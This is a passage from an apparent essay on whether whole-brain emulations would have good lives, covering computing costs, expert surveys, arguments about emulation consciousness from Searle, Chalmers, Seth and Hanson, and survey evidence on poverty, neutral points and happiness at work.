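| Route | What it offers | Open to a faithful emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | More minds, though no better a life for each | Yes |
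| Cheap upkeep | Comfort for little money, without illness or bad weather | Yes |
| Speed | More experienced years in each calendar year | Yes |
| Better mood | More of life at the pleasant end of the human range | Mostly not, without editing |
| Wider range of feeling | Pleasures more intense than any human has had | No |
| Easy wishes | Wishes that almost any world would satisfy | No |
| Stronger wishes | Wishes that count for more when they come true | No |
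| Objective goods | More knowledge, friendship and achievement | Partly, through extra time |
| Mind size | A larger or smaller mind, if that yields more welfare for the money | No |

The most dependable gains come from cheap upkeep, which would give emulations the virtual comfort and freedom from sickness that Hanson relies on, as well as freedom from bodily ageing. But anxiety and grief arise in the brain, so a faithful emulation of an anxious person could be just as anxious as that person, even in luxurious virtual surroundings.

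To change that, someone would have to edit the emulation. Shulman and Bostrom point out that pleasure and pain evolved because they helped us reproduce, not because they made us happy. Hunger limits how much we enjoy food, and boredom and tolerance reduce most other pleasures. They argue that changing this in humans would require difficult and expensive surgery or drugs, and that a radical change might destroy the person's identity. An emulation could be edited without surgery, but a radical change might still destroy its identity. The contract lawyer would still be recognisably herself after a modest lift in mood, but she might not be if she lost her capacity for boredom.

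Pleasures beyond the human range are more speculative. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution probably made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them as much. A designed mind might feel pleasures as strong as our worst pains. They add that misery beyond human experience may also be possible, so an owner with this technology could make an emulation's life far worse as well as far better.

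Improving lives by satisfying wishes matters mainly to desire theorists. A designer could build a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, a wish that would always be satisfied, but philosophers who exclude unreasonable wishes wouldn't count it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a designer could instead use ordinary wishes, such as those for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy close equivalents in virtual reality. An emulation would already have these wishes, so it could benefit too, unless it wanted the real thing.

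An emulation would gain less from the remaining routes. It could use extra years to learn more and keep friends longer, but it would still procrastinate, unlike the designed "super-achievers" that Shulman and Bostrom imagine. Running it would also mean paying to simulate a whole human brain. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of our cortex handles detailed vision, and that blind people are no less aware without it, so a smaller mind might have as much welfare and cost less to run.

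Without editing, then, an emulation could have a longer life with fewer physical troubles, but its ordinary mood would still be a human one.

### What a year of experience would cost

According to a post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, his rule that cost is roughly proportional to speed would hold for speeds up to perhaps a million times a human's. Suppose the lawyer's hardware costs $40 a day at human speed, and the price later falls to $4. A subjective year is a year as she experiences it.

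| Hardware price | Speed | Cost of a calendar year | Cost of a subjective year | Calendar time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 a day | Human | $14,600 | $14,600 | One year |
| $40 a day | 100 times human | $1,460,000 | $14,600 | 3.65 days |
| $4 a day | Human | $1,460 | $1,460 | One year |
| $4 a day | 100 times human | $146,000 | $1,460 | 3.65 days |

Running an emulation faster doesn't make each subjective year cheaper. An emulated lawyer running at a hundred times human speed pays a hundred times more per calendar year and gets a hundred subjective years, so she needs cheaper hardware to get more life for her money.

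Cheaper hardware would give an emulation more leisure only if her income held up. If her hardware costs $40 a day and she earns $45 for each day she works, she saves $5 per working day and can afford a day off after eight of them. If the hardware price fell to $4 and her wage stayed at $45, one day's work would pay for that day and ten days off. But if copying drove her wage down to $4.50, she would save 50 cents per working day and again need eight days' work for one day off. An emulation living on savings would get the full benefit of the lower price, since $1 million would buy 685 subjective years instead of 68.

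Running emulations faster makes their leisure more convenient for employers. At 100 times human speed, a day off takes 14.4 minutes of ordinary time, so clients would hardly notice it. Hanson therefore expects emulations to run especially fast during sleep and leisure. One reader of his post wondered whether "something important has been lost" if emulations are pressured to rest quickly. The rest would feel as long as ever to an emulation, but it could share that time only with friends running at the same speed.

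Running slowly helps a retired emulation mainly by giving her savings time to earn interest. If she had $14,600 and earned 5% a year above inflation, she could spend it all on one year at human speed, or live on the $730 of annual interest at a twentieth of human speed for as long as the investment lasted. The slower speed itself saves less than it seems to, because a calendar year at a thousandth of human speed contains under nine hours of experience.

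Slowing an emulation down stops being worthwhile at some point, because a slow emulation needs as much memory as a fast one. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports Hanson's middle estimate of that point as about a ten-billionth of human speed. An emulation that had run at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

These prices are far below today's. The 2026 analysis that estimated a human emulation would need 20,000 H100 chips assumed they rent for about $2 an hour each, but *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on the chip rental market, puts the price close to $3 by August. At $3, a subjective year would cost about $530 million, or a fifth of that if the same chips could run the emulation at five times human speed. The computing power required is very uncertain. The lowest estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues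 cite for a human brain, 10^15 operations a second, is roughly what a single H100 can do in theory, and one chip would cost about $26,000 a year to rent.

The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. If that continued and rents fell accordingly, $530 million would fall to $14,600 in about 26 years. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the bottleneck is often moving data between chips, which has improved much more slowly than processing, so it could take longer. But they also think that software that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could cut the computing needed by a factor of a hundred or more, which would save over a decade.

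### What experts expect

People who have thought about digital minds are mildly optimistic about their welfare. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025): 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 academics from philosophy, cognitive science and other fields, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

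Participants rated the expected net welfare, taken collectively, of all the digital minds that would exist ten years after the first one. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 roughly neutral. The 52 people who answered gave a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4, and 20% expected a negative outcome.

Total welfare can be positive even if most of the lives aren't worth living. If nine minds each have a welfare of −1 and a tenth has +20, the total is +11. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are especially likely or important.

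Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system based on machine learning, created by 2040, so their answers aren't a forecast about emulations either. Some of their reasons don't apply to emulations. Those who feared suffering during training were thinking of systems that learn through reward and punishment, whereas an emulation starts with an adult's skills. Optimists thought developers might link success at a task to pleasant experience, but an emulation's pleasures would come from the brain it was copied from. The worries about mistreatment, monotonous work and lack of autonomy apply to both.

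In separate questions, participants gave a median probability of 88% that brain simulations, including emulations, could in principle have experiences, and 70% that machine-learning systems could. They gave only a 15% probability that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation.

Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey were also sceptical about super-beneficiaries, which are minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. When asked what share of digital welfare would come from super-beneficiaries ten years after the first digital mind, they gave a median answer of 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. Some saw no commercial reason to build such minds, and others doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power.

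### Boredom and decline

In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become intolerably dull. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a person of her character has already happened to her, and she has grown cold and indifferent and refuses another dose. An emulation of a 42-year-old that ran at 100 times human speed would reach the same point in three calendar years.

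The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures are repeatable. Climbing a mountain may be worth doing only once, but people go back to music, good food and their friends after a rest and enjoy them again. Williams's argument is also about endless lives. If the lawyer enjoyed her first three centuries and then stopped, her life would still have been much longer than a human's and could easily have been better.

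Shulman and Bostrom's more drastic suggestion is to make emulations less prone to boredom. A hedonist should welcome this. An objective list theorist might object that the lawyer's boredom after forty years of contract review is a sensible response to her work, and that removing it would make the work bearable without making it more worthwhile.

Hanson expects brains to become less flexible with experience, so that after a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones. Nobody knows whether this is right, since no human has lived much longer than 120 years. But an emulation too inflexible to compete for jobs needn't be unhappy. Hanson expects older emulations to be calmer and less neurotic, and to prefer peace to excitement, so they seem suited to retirement if someone pays for it.

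### Getting used to comfort

People seem to get used to good fortune, but not completely. This matters for emulations because a virtual palace would not make one happy for long if it soon got used to whatever it had. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people from the same area. The winners rated their current happiness at 4.0 out of 5 and the others at 3.8, a difference too small to mean much in such small groups. In a much larger Swedish study, published by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini in 2020, big winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, though the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller.

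The objection is much stronger against the palace than against freedom from pain. The lawyer will stop noticing that she has no toothache, but she will still be better off because she isn't in pain. An edit that raised her usual mood might also avoid the problem, since it would change the level she returns to after good or bad news.

People also judge their lives by comparison. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson argues that poverty would hurt emulations less because most of them would be poor, so they would feel less of the pain of low status. Caplan thinks Hanson greatly overstates emulations' quality of life. Hanson's point is plausible for emulations who compare themselves with one another, but Alice's copy could also compare her life with the one she remembers, in which she earned $400 a day.

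### Bodies and families

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute about whether an emulation would need a copy of the original's own body. One side argues that hormones and metabolism constantly affect mood, and that motor skills depend on the dimensions of particular limbs. A pianist in a generic body might be unable to play. The other side replies that people remain themselves when they lose limbs, receive new organs or hear through cochlear implants, and that an emulation that could still learn should be able to adapt to a new body. This reply answers the concern about identity well but only partly answers the concern about welfare, because people can remain themselves and still miss what they have lost. For someone who had been ill or disabled, though, a well-made virtual body might be an improvement.

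Families are harder to replace. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams, whose members would mostly socialise with one another and retire at the same time. A married couple could also be copied together, so that each copy would still have a spouse who remembered the wedding. This wouldn't help a copy whose husband never agreed to a scan. If he is still biological and she runs at 100 times human speed, a minute's wait for his answer would feel to her like 100 minutes. She could slow down to talk to him, but her colleagues would live through weeks while she spent an evening at his speed.

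### Who would pay for it

Shulman and Bostrom's argument is about what technology would allow, but owners of emulations might have no reason to pay for welfare that earns them nothing. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants said that happier minds might be more productive, more stable or easier to sell. Others expected developers to aim for usefulness and neglect welfare altogether.

Some improvements would cost so little that an owner might allow them even if they brought no return. Suppose engineers spend $10 million on an edit that makes Dev more cheerful and leaves his work unchanged. Across 200,000 copies that each run for a thousand days, the edit costs 5 cents per copy per day. An extra hour of daily rest costs $1.67 per copy per day in computing, over thirty times as much, and the owner has to pay it again for every copy, every day. If owners aren't hostile and the law doesn't require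 more of them, workers are more likely to get a better mood than free evenings. On a hedonist view, that could be enough to make their lives very good. It would do much less for Alice's copy if she wants an evening with her family.

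## The view that emulations would feel nothing

Making an emulation act more cheerful benefits it only if it feels cheerful. Suppose Dev's copies joke with clients, grumble about deadlines and say they are glad to exist, but experience no more than a patient does under general anaesthetic. A hedonist would say that such a life is neither good nor bad for the one living it. It wouldn't even be at the zero level, because there would be no feelings to add up. Neither overwork nor a virtual palace would make any difference to these workers' welfare. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) says that claims about AIs' welfare are "nonsense" if AIs only simulate feelings.

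### Storms, circuits and living bodies

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for this view in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols. The man passes out notes that read like a native speaker's but understands none of them, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. To address programs that copy a brain, he imagined the man instead opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything. In his view, brains produce minds through their biology, so simulating a brain wouldn't produce a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

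A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator really does add, so the comparison holds only for some things. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) proposes a test for when a simulation has what it simulates, based on what happens when someone interferes with it. The machine has the brain's organisation, and isn't merely described as having it, if changing the number that stands for a synapse alters everything downstream as the same change would in the brain, and if those numbers mark real differences in how the machine works. A film of brain activity fails this test because altering one frame leaves the next unchanged. An emulation saved on a disk fails because nothing is happening in it. A giant table that listed a reply to every possible conversation would also fail, even though it could talk perfectly.

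They then prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, any machine with the same organisation as a conscious brain has the same experience. They acknowledge that this follows almost directly from the definitions. The proof shows that calling an emulation "only a simulation" doesn't settle whether it is conscious, but Searle could deny that consciousness depends only on organisation. He would then have to say what else in the brain matters, and he never said much more than that its biology does.

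According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts, acting together, constrain one another's past and future states more than they would separately. Two neurons that excite each other do this directly, but an ordinary computer simulating them stores them as two entries in memory, which a processor fetches, updates and puts back. In 2024, Findlay and colleagues applied the theory to small networks of simple on-off units and to a basic computer simulating them. The computer reproduced everything the networks did but lacked their integrated structure. By the same reasoning, an emulation could say everything the original person would say and feel nothing.

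Kanai and Ma object that the theory's defenders choose the computer's hardware components as the units to analyse, when other groupings might capture its organisation better. They also point out that the conclusion depends on the theory's rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. Without that rule, an emulation might have experience at the level of its simulated neurons, regardless of whether its transistors did. The evidence for the theory in humans is mixed. A large experiment published in *Nature* in 2025, with 256 participants, didn't find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the cortex that the theory predicted. That result doesn't bear directly on computers, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on what the theory implies about them.

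Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. He argues that a brain can't be divided into software and hardware, because what a neuron does is closely connected to how it feeds and maintains itself. In his account, feelings begin with the brain regulating a body that will die if the regulation fails, whereas a virtual heart in an emulation wouldn't be keeping anything alive.

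Hanson holds nearly the opposite view of brains. On Overcoming Bias he argues that the mind is literally a signal processor, and that signal processors work by keeping their signals separate from the rest of their physics. This disagreement about brains is partly empirical. If emulations that modeled only spikes and synapses worked well, Seth's claim that brains can't be divided this way would look weaker. But Seth could still say that the emulations behaved like people without feeling anything.

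The choice of hardware matters to some of these views and not to others.

| View | Program on an ordinary computer | Brain built from chips wired like neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious, if it keeps the brain's organisation | Conscious |
| Searle | Not by running the program | Only if the chips have the brain's causal powers |
| Integrated information theory | Not as a person | Probably conscious |
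| Seth | Probably not | Probably not, unless it is in some sense alive |

Integrated information theory implies that the lawyer would start to have experiences if an operator moved her saved state from an ordinary server to brain-like chips, and would stop having them if the operator moved her back. She would describe her day the same way throughout.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers published the most influential argument against the view that emulations would feel nothing in 1995. Suppose a surgeon operates on Clara, one of the lawyers, while she is still biological.

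1. The surgeon replaces one of her neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. The other neurons receive the same signals as before, so Clara behaves as before.
2. The surgeon repeats this until no neurons are left. At every stage she says what she would have said anyway, including about her feelings.
3. Suppose that at the end she feels nothing. Then her experience either stopped suddenly or faded.
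4. If it stopped suddenly, one chip among 86 billion neurons switched off a vivid mind. That would be an extraordinary law of nature.
5. If it faded, there was a stage at which Clara looked at a bright red apple, had only a dull pink experience, and sincerely called it bright red. She was attentive and reasoning well, yet she was wrong about almost everything she felt and couldn't notice.
6. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe, so he concludes that her experience most likely stayed the same.

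He adds a variation in which the surgeon leaves a neural circuit in place beside its silicon replacement and flips a switch between them. If silicon gave Clara a different experience, she would see the apple flicker between red and, say, blue, but she would not be inclined to mention it.

Seth would resist the first step. He doubts that a chip could do everything a neuron does, because neurons also respond to chemicals and have a metabolism. This is a serious practical objection, but Chalmers's argument only requires the chip to reproduce whatever affects the other neurons.

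Someone could also accept that Clara's experience would fade without her noticing. Some people who go blind after damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these patients, unlike Clara, also have something wrong with their thinking. He seems right about the patients, but that doesn't prove that an error like Clara's is impossible.

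The argument also ends with a brain made of chips, which most supporters of integrated information theory would call conscious. To reach a program on an ordinary computer, Chalmers has to merge the chips two at a time until a single processor does all the computing. The theory's defenders would say that Clara's experience fades during the merging without her noticing. Their position is consistent, but it commits them to what Chalmers finds absurd, that a clear-headed person could lose nearly all her experience with no way to find out.

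### Why an emulation's word would not settle it

An emulation would sincerely say that it had feelings. In *Feels Data Is In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that signals between brain cells seem enough to explain why people say and believe that they feel. An emulation would have the same signals, so it would say and believe the same things for the same reasons. A video game character's lines about pain, by contrast, are scripted.

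Hanson isn't certain that emulations would feel anything. He says the same signals would produce the same reports whether or not anyone felt anything, and that this applies to other people, our past selves and the other half of our brains. He therefore expects no future discovery to settle the question. If he has to guess, he prefers a simple rule and leans towards the view that nearly everything feels something, though most things have dull feelings and don't know about them.

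His argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that the original person has feelings but her emulation doesn't. If the signals fully explain why the original says she is in pain, and the pain is something extra, then the pain does nothing to make her say so and she is right only by luck. A follower of Seth or Tononi can reply that in her brain the living tissue, or its physical structure, both constitutes the pain and causes the report, while in the emulation something else causes the same report. Similarly, a smoke alarm sounds the same whether a fire or the test button sets it off, but the button bypasses the smoke detector, whereas an emulation would reproduce every step between the injury and the complaint.

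Asking the first emulations whether they feel anything might not settle the matter. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving brains, one respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, remain enthusiastic. Similarly, an emulation of Caplan would presumably go on arguing that emulations feel nothing, while believing that he himself had feelings until someone told him he was an emulation.

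### Caplan and Hanson in June 2016

Caplan's doubts that emulations would be conscious explain much of his quarrel with *The Age of Em*. He complained on Econlib that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind", citing how little the book says about biological humans. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he estimates that they get about 2% of the book and says a truly agnostic author would have given them about half.

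Hanson treated this as a complaint about language and emphasis. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he replied that nobody could read a book that kept replacing "people" with "machines that act like humans", and that very little happens to biological humans in the year or two the era lasts. Caplan found the second reason bizarre. In his rejoinder on Econlib (2016), he pointed out that humans would become "fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight", and asked how happy they would be and how many children they would have. He thought ignoring all this made sense only if emulations were literally conscious.

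Hanson then scored possible futures, and human extinction took only a tenth of a point off his score for the age of emulations. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that an infinite population of emulations wouldn't make up for any of it. Hanson replied in the comments that a tenth of a point was a huge harm, since the total value of the future was huge. He also said that Caplan's horror made sense only to people who thought a conscious creature had to contain many atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen atoms), a "bizarrely numerological moral theory". This objection works against someone who just prefers flesh to silicon, but not against Seth, who says what he thinks living matter contributes.

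Each man could accept the other's verdict if he changed his mind about whether emulations feel anything. If they feel nothing, the age of emulations is a world of rich, idle humans with very good machines, and losing the humans would mean losing everyone whose life counts. If emulations feel as we do, humans are a tiny minority of those whose lives count.

Caplan argued in August that talking like a conscious being proves very little about whether something is conscious. We can't observe anyone else's feelings, so we have to infer them, and many unconscious things express feelings. *War and Peace* expresses far more complex feelings than a mouse does, but only the mouse is conscious. A monk who takes a vow of silence is still conscious.

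The comparison with a novel is a good argument against trusting what a chatbot says about itself, but it is much weaker against emulations. The feelings in a novel came from its author, and nothing happens inside the book when someone reads it. One of Caplan's readers asked at which neuron he would expect to lose consciousness if someone replaced his brain bit by bit. Another defended him with a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the people of China act as neurons by sending one another radio signals. It seems absurd that the whole nation would have a mind, but someone who had never encountered a brain would find it just as absurd that cells that individually understand nothing could together have one.

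### How many people expect emulations to be conscious

Caviola and Saad's participants considered brain simulations the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of having experiences, giving a mean probability of 81% that some could in principle have them. One participant said they judged systems by their similarity to structures known to have a mental life, which favours emulations, but added that the space of all minds is very large. Another thought brain-like chips were more promising than simulations because the chips would replicate the brain's functions, while simulations arguably only simulate them.

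That is probably higher than a broader group of experts would give. In a 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite, functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness among philosophers of mind, but only 36% accepted or leaned towards it. The question was also whether any brain simulation could have experiences. That is easier to agree with than the claim that a particular emulation on a particular server does.

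The public is much more sceptical. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which 3,455 participants imagined AI systems that they couldn't tell apart from humans. On average, they rated even the most advanced systems about as conscious as an ant. Ratings were higher when the system was described as an exact digital copy of a human brain or as having a physical body.

### Fainter or different feelings

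An emulation might have different experiences from its original. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* says that different hardware could produce different emotions, which might not be as positive as ours.

Kanai and Ma offer a way to think about small differences. No emulation will match a brain exactly, so they assume that

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation

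where L measures how sensitive experience is to changes in organisation. If L is 2, an emulation whose organisation is 3% off has experiences at most 6% off. Nobody knows how to measure either difference, or whether L is small. If tiny physical changes can transform experience, a very accurate emulation could still feel quite unlike its original.

If all of an emulation's feelings were fainter by the same proportion, a good life would still be good. Suppose the original has 40 units of pleasure and 30 of pain, so her life is worth +10. An emulation that felt everything at a tenth of the strength would have 4 and 3, or +1. But if only the pleasures faded, the total would be 4 − 30 = −26. Chalmers's argument gives some reason to doubt that this would happen, because it would be very strange for someone to lose nine-tenths of her pleasure and still sincerely say that she was enjoying herself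 as much as ever.

### Desires without experience

If welfare is getting what one wants, an emulation that felt nothing might still have welfare. Shiller (2026) notes in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that digital minds might lack many conscious experiences and still have strong desires, and that philosophers disagree about whether those desires would be enough for welfare. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini have argued that they could be. Dev's copy plans, bargains and gives things up to get what it is after, and on many accounts of desire, that is all it takes to want something.

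The 50 people who answered Caviola and Saad's question gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 20%, that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for experience. Some said that only experiences can be good or bad in themselves. Others suspected that a system without experience couldn't really want anything. Caviola and Saad treat the answers with caution, because many participants said they had hardly thought about the question, and those who rejected the idea rarely addressed the arguments for it.

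Even if desires are enough, emulations might fare badly, because much of what people want is experience. Alice's copy wants an evening with her family partly for the pleasure of it, and if she can't feel pleasure, that part of her wish fails however the evening goes. Her wish that her children prosper could still come true. So an unconscious emulation with ordinary human desires might get almost nothing it wanted for itself, while getting most of what it wanted in the outside world.

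### Weighing a life that nobody may be living

The obvious way to handle the uncertainty is to multiply an emulation's welfare by the probability that it is conscious. With an 80% chance of consciousness, a life that would be worth +10 counts as +8, and one that would be worth −10 counts as −8. Because the probability never changes the sign, someone who wants to know only whether the life would be good for the emulation can assume that it is conscious and ask how it would feel.

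The probability that emulations are conscious matters when helping them would make someone else worse off. Suppose an hour's rest would benefit Dev by 5 units if he is conscious, but would make a human worse off by 1 unit. The rest is worth giving if the chance that he is conscious is above 20%. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* warns that people could make a serious error either way, by neglecting vast numbers of sentient minds or by making sacrifices for machines that feel nothing.

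Whether emulations would be conscious matters most if they would replace people. Suppose that the 10 billion people in Parfit's world A are human and the 2,000 billion in world Z are emulations. A is certain to contain 1,000 billion units of welfare. If emulations have an 80% chance of being conscious, Z's expected total is 1,600 billion. Someone who ranks worlds by expected total should prefer Z as long as that chance is above 50%. But the emulations would all be of the same kind, so probably either all of them would be conscious or none would. Choosing Z would therefore mean accepting a 20% chance of a world where nobody feels anything. Many people would refuse that gamble even if they agreed that Z has the higher expected total.

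The arithmetic also gives strange results when the number of emulations is large enough. With 200 trillion emulations at +1 each, even a 1% chance of consciousness gives an expected 2,000 billion units, twice the human total. Someone as doubtful as Caplan would then have to give up the human world for machines that almost certainly feel nothing. He could reasonably distrust the method for that reason.

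## What people in poor, overworked or confined lives say about them

If emulations do feel, the closest evidence on how they would feel comes from people who already live part of the life Hanson predicts. Researchers have interviewed people who sleep on the pavements of Calcutta, questioned office workers in the middle of the day, and written to patients who can move little more than their eyes. Their answers apply only partly to emulations. These people weren't selected for liking their lives, as emulations might be, and they get hungry and ill. Most of them could also quit a job or refuse treatment, which might be impossible for an emulation running on someone else's hardware.

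### Satisfaction among the very poor

For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), the psychologists Biswas-Diener and Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, in brothels or on the street. A summary quoted in *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012) gives their average life satisfaction as 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 3, just below the midpoint. Students at Calcutta University averaged 2.43. The people interviewed rated the parts of their lives higher than the whole, with averages of 2.56 for their own morality, 2.55 for food, 2.50 for family and 2.40 for friends. Even income, which they rated lowest, averaged 2.12.

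Hanson's case relies heavily on emulations being free of hunger. But these people were already fairly satisfied with their food, so ending hunger might raise a poor person's satisfaction less than outsiders expect.

A second study suggests that company matters more. Biswas-Diener and Diener (2006), in *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, interviewed 186 homeless people in Calcutta, California and a tent camp in Portland, Oregon. Average life satisfaction was positive in Calcutta and slightly negative in both American groups, although the Americans lived in a far richer country. A likely explanation is that pavement dwellers in Calcutta often live with their families, while homeless Americans are more often alone. A copy of the contract lawyer starts work without her husband, so in that respect she is closer to the Americans. Copying a married couple together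 would let them keep each other's company, as the families in Calcutta do.

Both samples are small. The World Happiness Report uses Gallup polls of far more people, who rate their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). In the 2025 edition, Finland averaged 7.74, India 4.39, Sierra Leone 3.00 and Afghanistan 1.36. A life at 3 is worth living only if the zero level, above which lives are worth living, is below 3 on this ladder.

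### Where the ladder crosses zero

Several surveys have asked people where the neutral point is. Dupret and Plant collected the results in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026), written for the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to measure and improve wellbeing.

| What the survey asked about | Average answer, 0 to 10 | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya |
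| The point at which life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79 people in the UK |
| Trading length of life against quality | 2.00 | 75 people in the UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35 people, probably in the UK |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK |
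| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128 people in the UK |
| The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101 people, probably in the UK |

The average of the eight is 2.82. If that is the zero level, Afghanistan is the only country whose average life falls below it. If the zero level is 5.30, India and nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa also fall below it, and if it is 0.56, no country does.

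Much of the spread comes from wording. Questions about death get low answers, while questions about satisfaction get answers near the middle. In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, described in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, answers to the two kinds of question were four points apart. Fear of death and duties to others could explain the gap. If employers selected emulations for attachment to life, the gap would widen, and asking an emulated worker when she would rather be dead would reveal even less about her welfare than asking a human does.

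Dupret and Plant argue that the right zero point depends on what welfare is. A hedonist should probably put it at 5 on a happiness scale, where someone is neither happy nor unhappy. Someone who thinks welfare is satisfaction with one's life can let people choose their own zero point. Both 0 and 5 have troubling implications. If the zero point is 0, no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, and if it is 5, prolonging the lives of a great many poor people would be bad for them.

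An emulation at 4 out of 10 has a life worth living if the neutral point is 2, but not if it is 5. A thousand subjective years at 4 would total +2,000 in the first case and −1,000 in the second. Someone at 7 has a life worth living in both cases, though it counts as better with the lower neutral point.

Other surveys don't use a scale. On his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summarises research from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Among Americans, 16% said their lives contained more suffering than happiness, 40% said the reverse and 44% said they were about even. Only 9% wished they had never been born, and the answers in India were similar. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% said their lives contained more suffering than happiness but didn't wish they had never been born. A hedonist and a desire theorist would disagree about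 whether those people's lives were worth living, just as they would about a miserable emulation that wants to go on living.

People who imagine poverty judge it harshly. *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf and colleagues, 2025) asked 20,000 people in seven countries, from Nigeria to the United States, about a drug that would lengthen their lives but leave their households poor. The typical respondent would accept no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. The paper's central estimate is that a year in poverty is worth a quarter of an ordinary year. The estimate could not have been negative, because the method assumes that poverty is never worse than death. The respondents were also judging human poverty, which brings bad housing and untreated illness, whereas an emulation on a subsistence wage would mainly lack free time.

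### How work feels while people do it

The best evidence on working time comes from *Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013), which analysed 1.3 million reports that 20,946 British workers made through a phone app. At random moments, the app asked them to rate their happiness on a slider from "not at all" to "extremely" and say what they were doing. They averaged 69 out of 100 when they weren't working and about 61 when they were. Of the 40 activities listed, only being ill in bed went with lower happiness than work.

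Going by these figures, someone awake for sixteen hours would average roughly 65 if they worked for eight of them and 63 if they worked for twelve. The true drop would probably be larger, because work in the evening or at the weekend went with a further loss of about two and a half points. Even so, on these numbers long hours would make a typical life somewhat less pleasant without making it miserable. For humans, long hours also raise the risk of strokes and heart disease, which an emulation can't have.

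The slider's lowest setting means "not at all happy", which covers both boredom and despair, so nobody can say which number a hedonist should count as neutral.

Working conditions made a large difference. Happiness was about 6.5 points lower when people worked at their workplace, but less than 3 points lower when they worked at home. People who chatted while they worked were about as happy as people who weren't working. In an earlier study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, 909 American women also felt worse at work than during almost any other activity, and they felt particularly bad when they were with their boss. On this evidence, emulations would gain more from the copied teams that Hanson expects than from a virtual palace.

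When Bryson and MacKerron compared moments at which people felt equally relaxed, the drop in happiness from working shrank to less than one point. That suggests most of the unpleasantness of work is stress, though relaxed people tend to be happier whatever they are doing. Calm workers of the kind Hanson predicts might therefore hardly mind a twelve-hour day, but workers kept anxious to improve their proofreading would mind it a lot.

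Employers would also look for people who enjoy work more than the average person does. Some of the 20,946 people in the sample must have been happier at work than at home, and an employer could copy one of them thousands of times. The sample was young and had roughly twice the typical British income, so it is weak evidence about people in the worst jobs. However, work lowered mood by about three points less among its poorest members than among those with middle incomes.

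People who feel low at work wouldn't necessarily be better off without a job. People who lose their jobs become much less satisfied with their lives, and usually stay that way until they find another. A hedonist would give more weight to the moods people report by phone, and a desire theorist to their wish for a job.

### Hours people would rather skip

In unpublished research, the psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene asked 8,500 people at random times whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if it would still get done. MacAskill, quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip*, reports that participants would have skipped 40% of their lives. Their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and the bad outweighed the good for more than a tenth of them.

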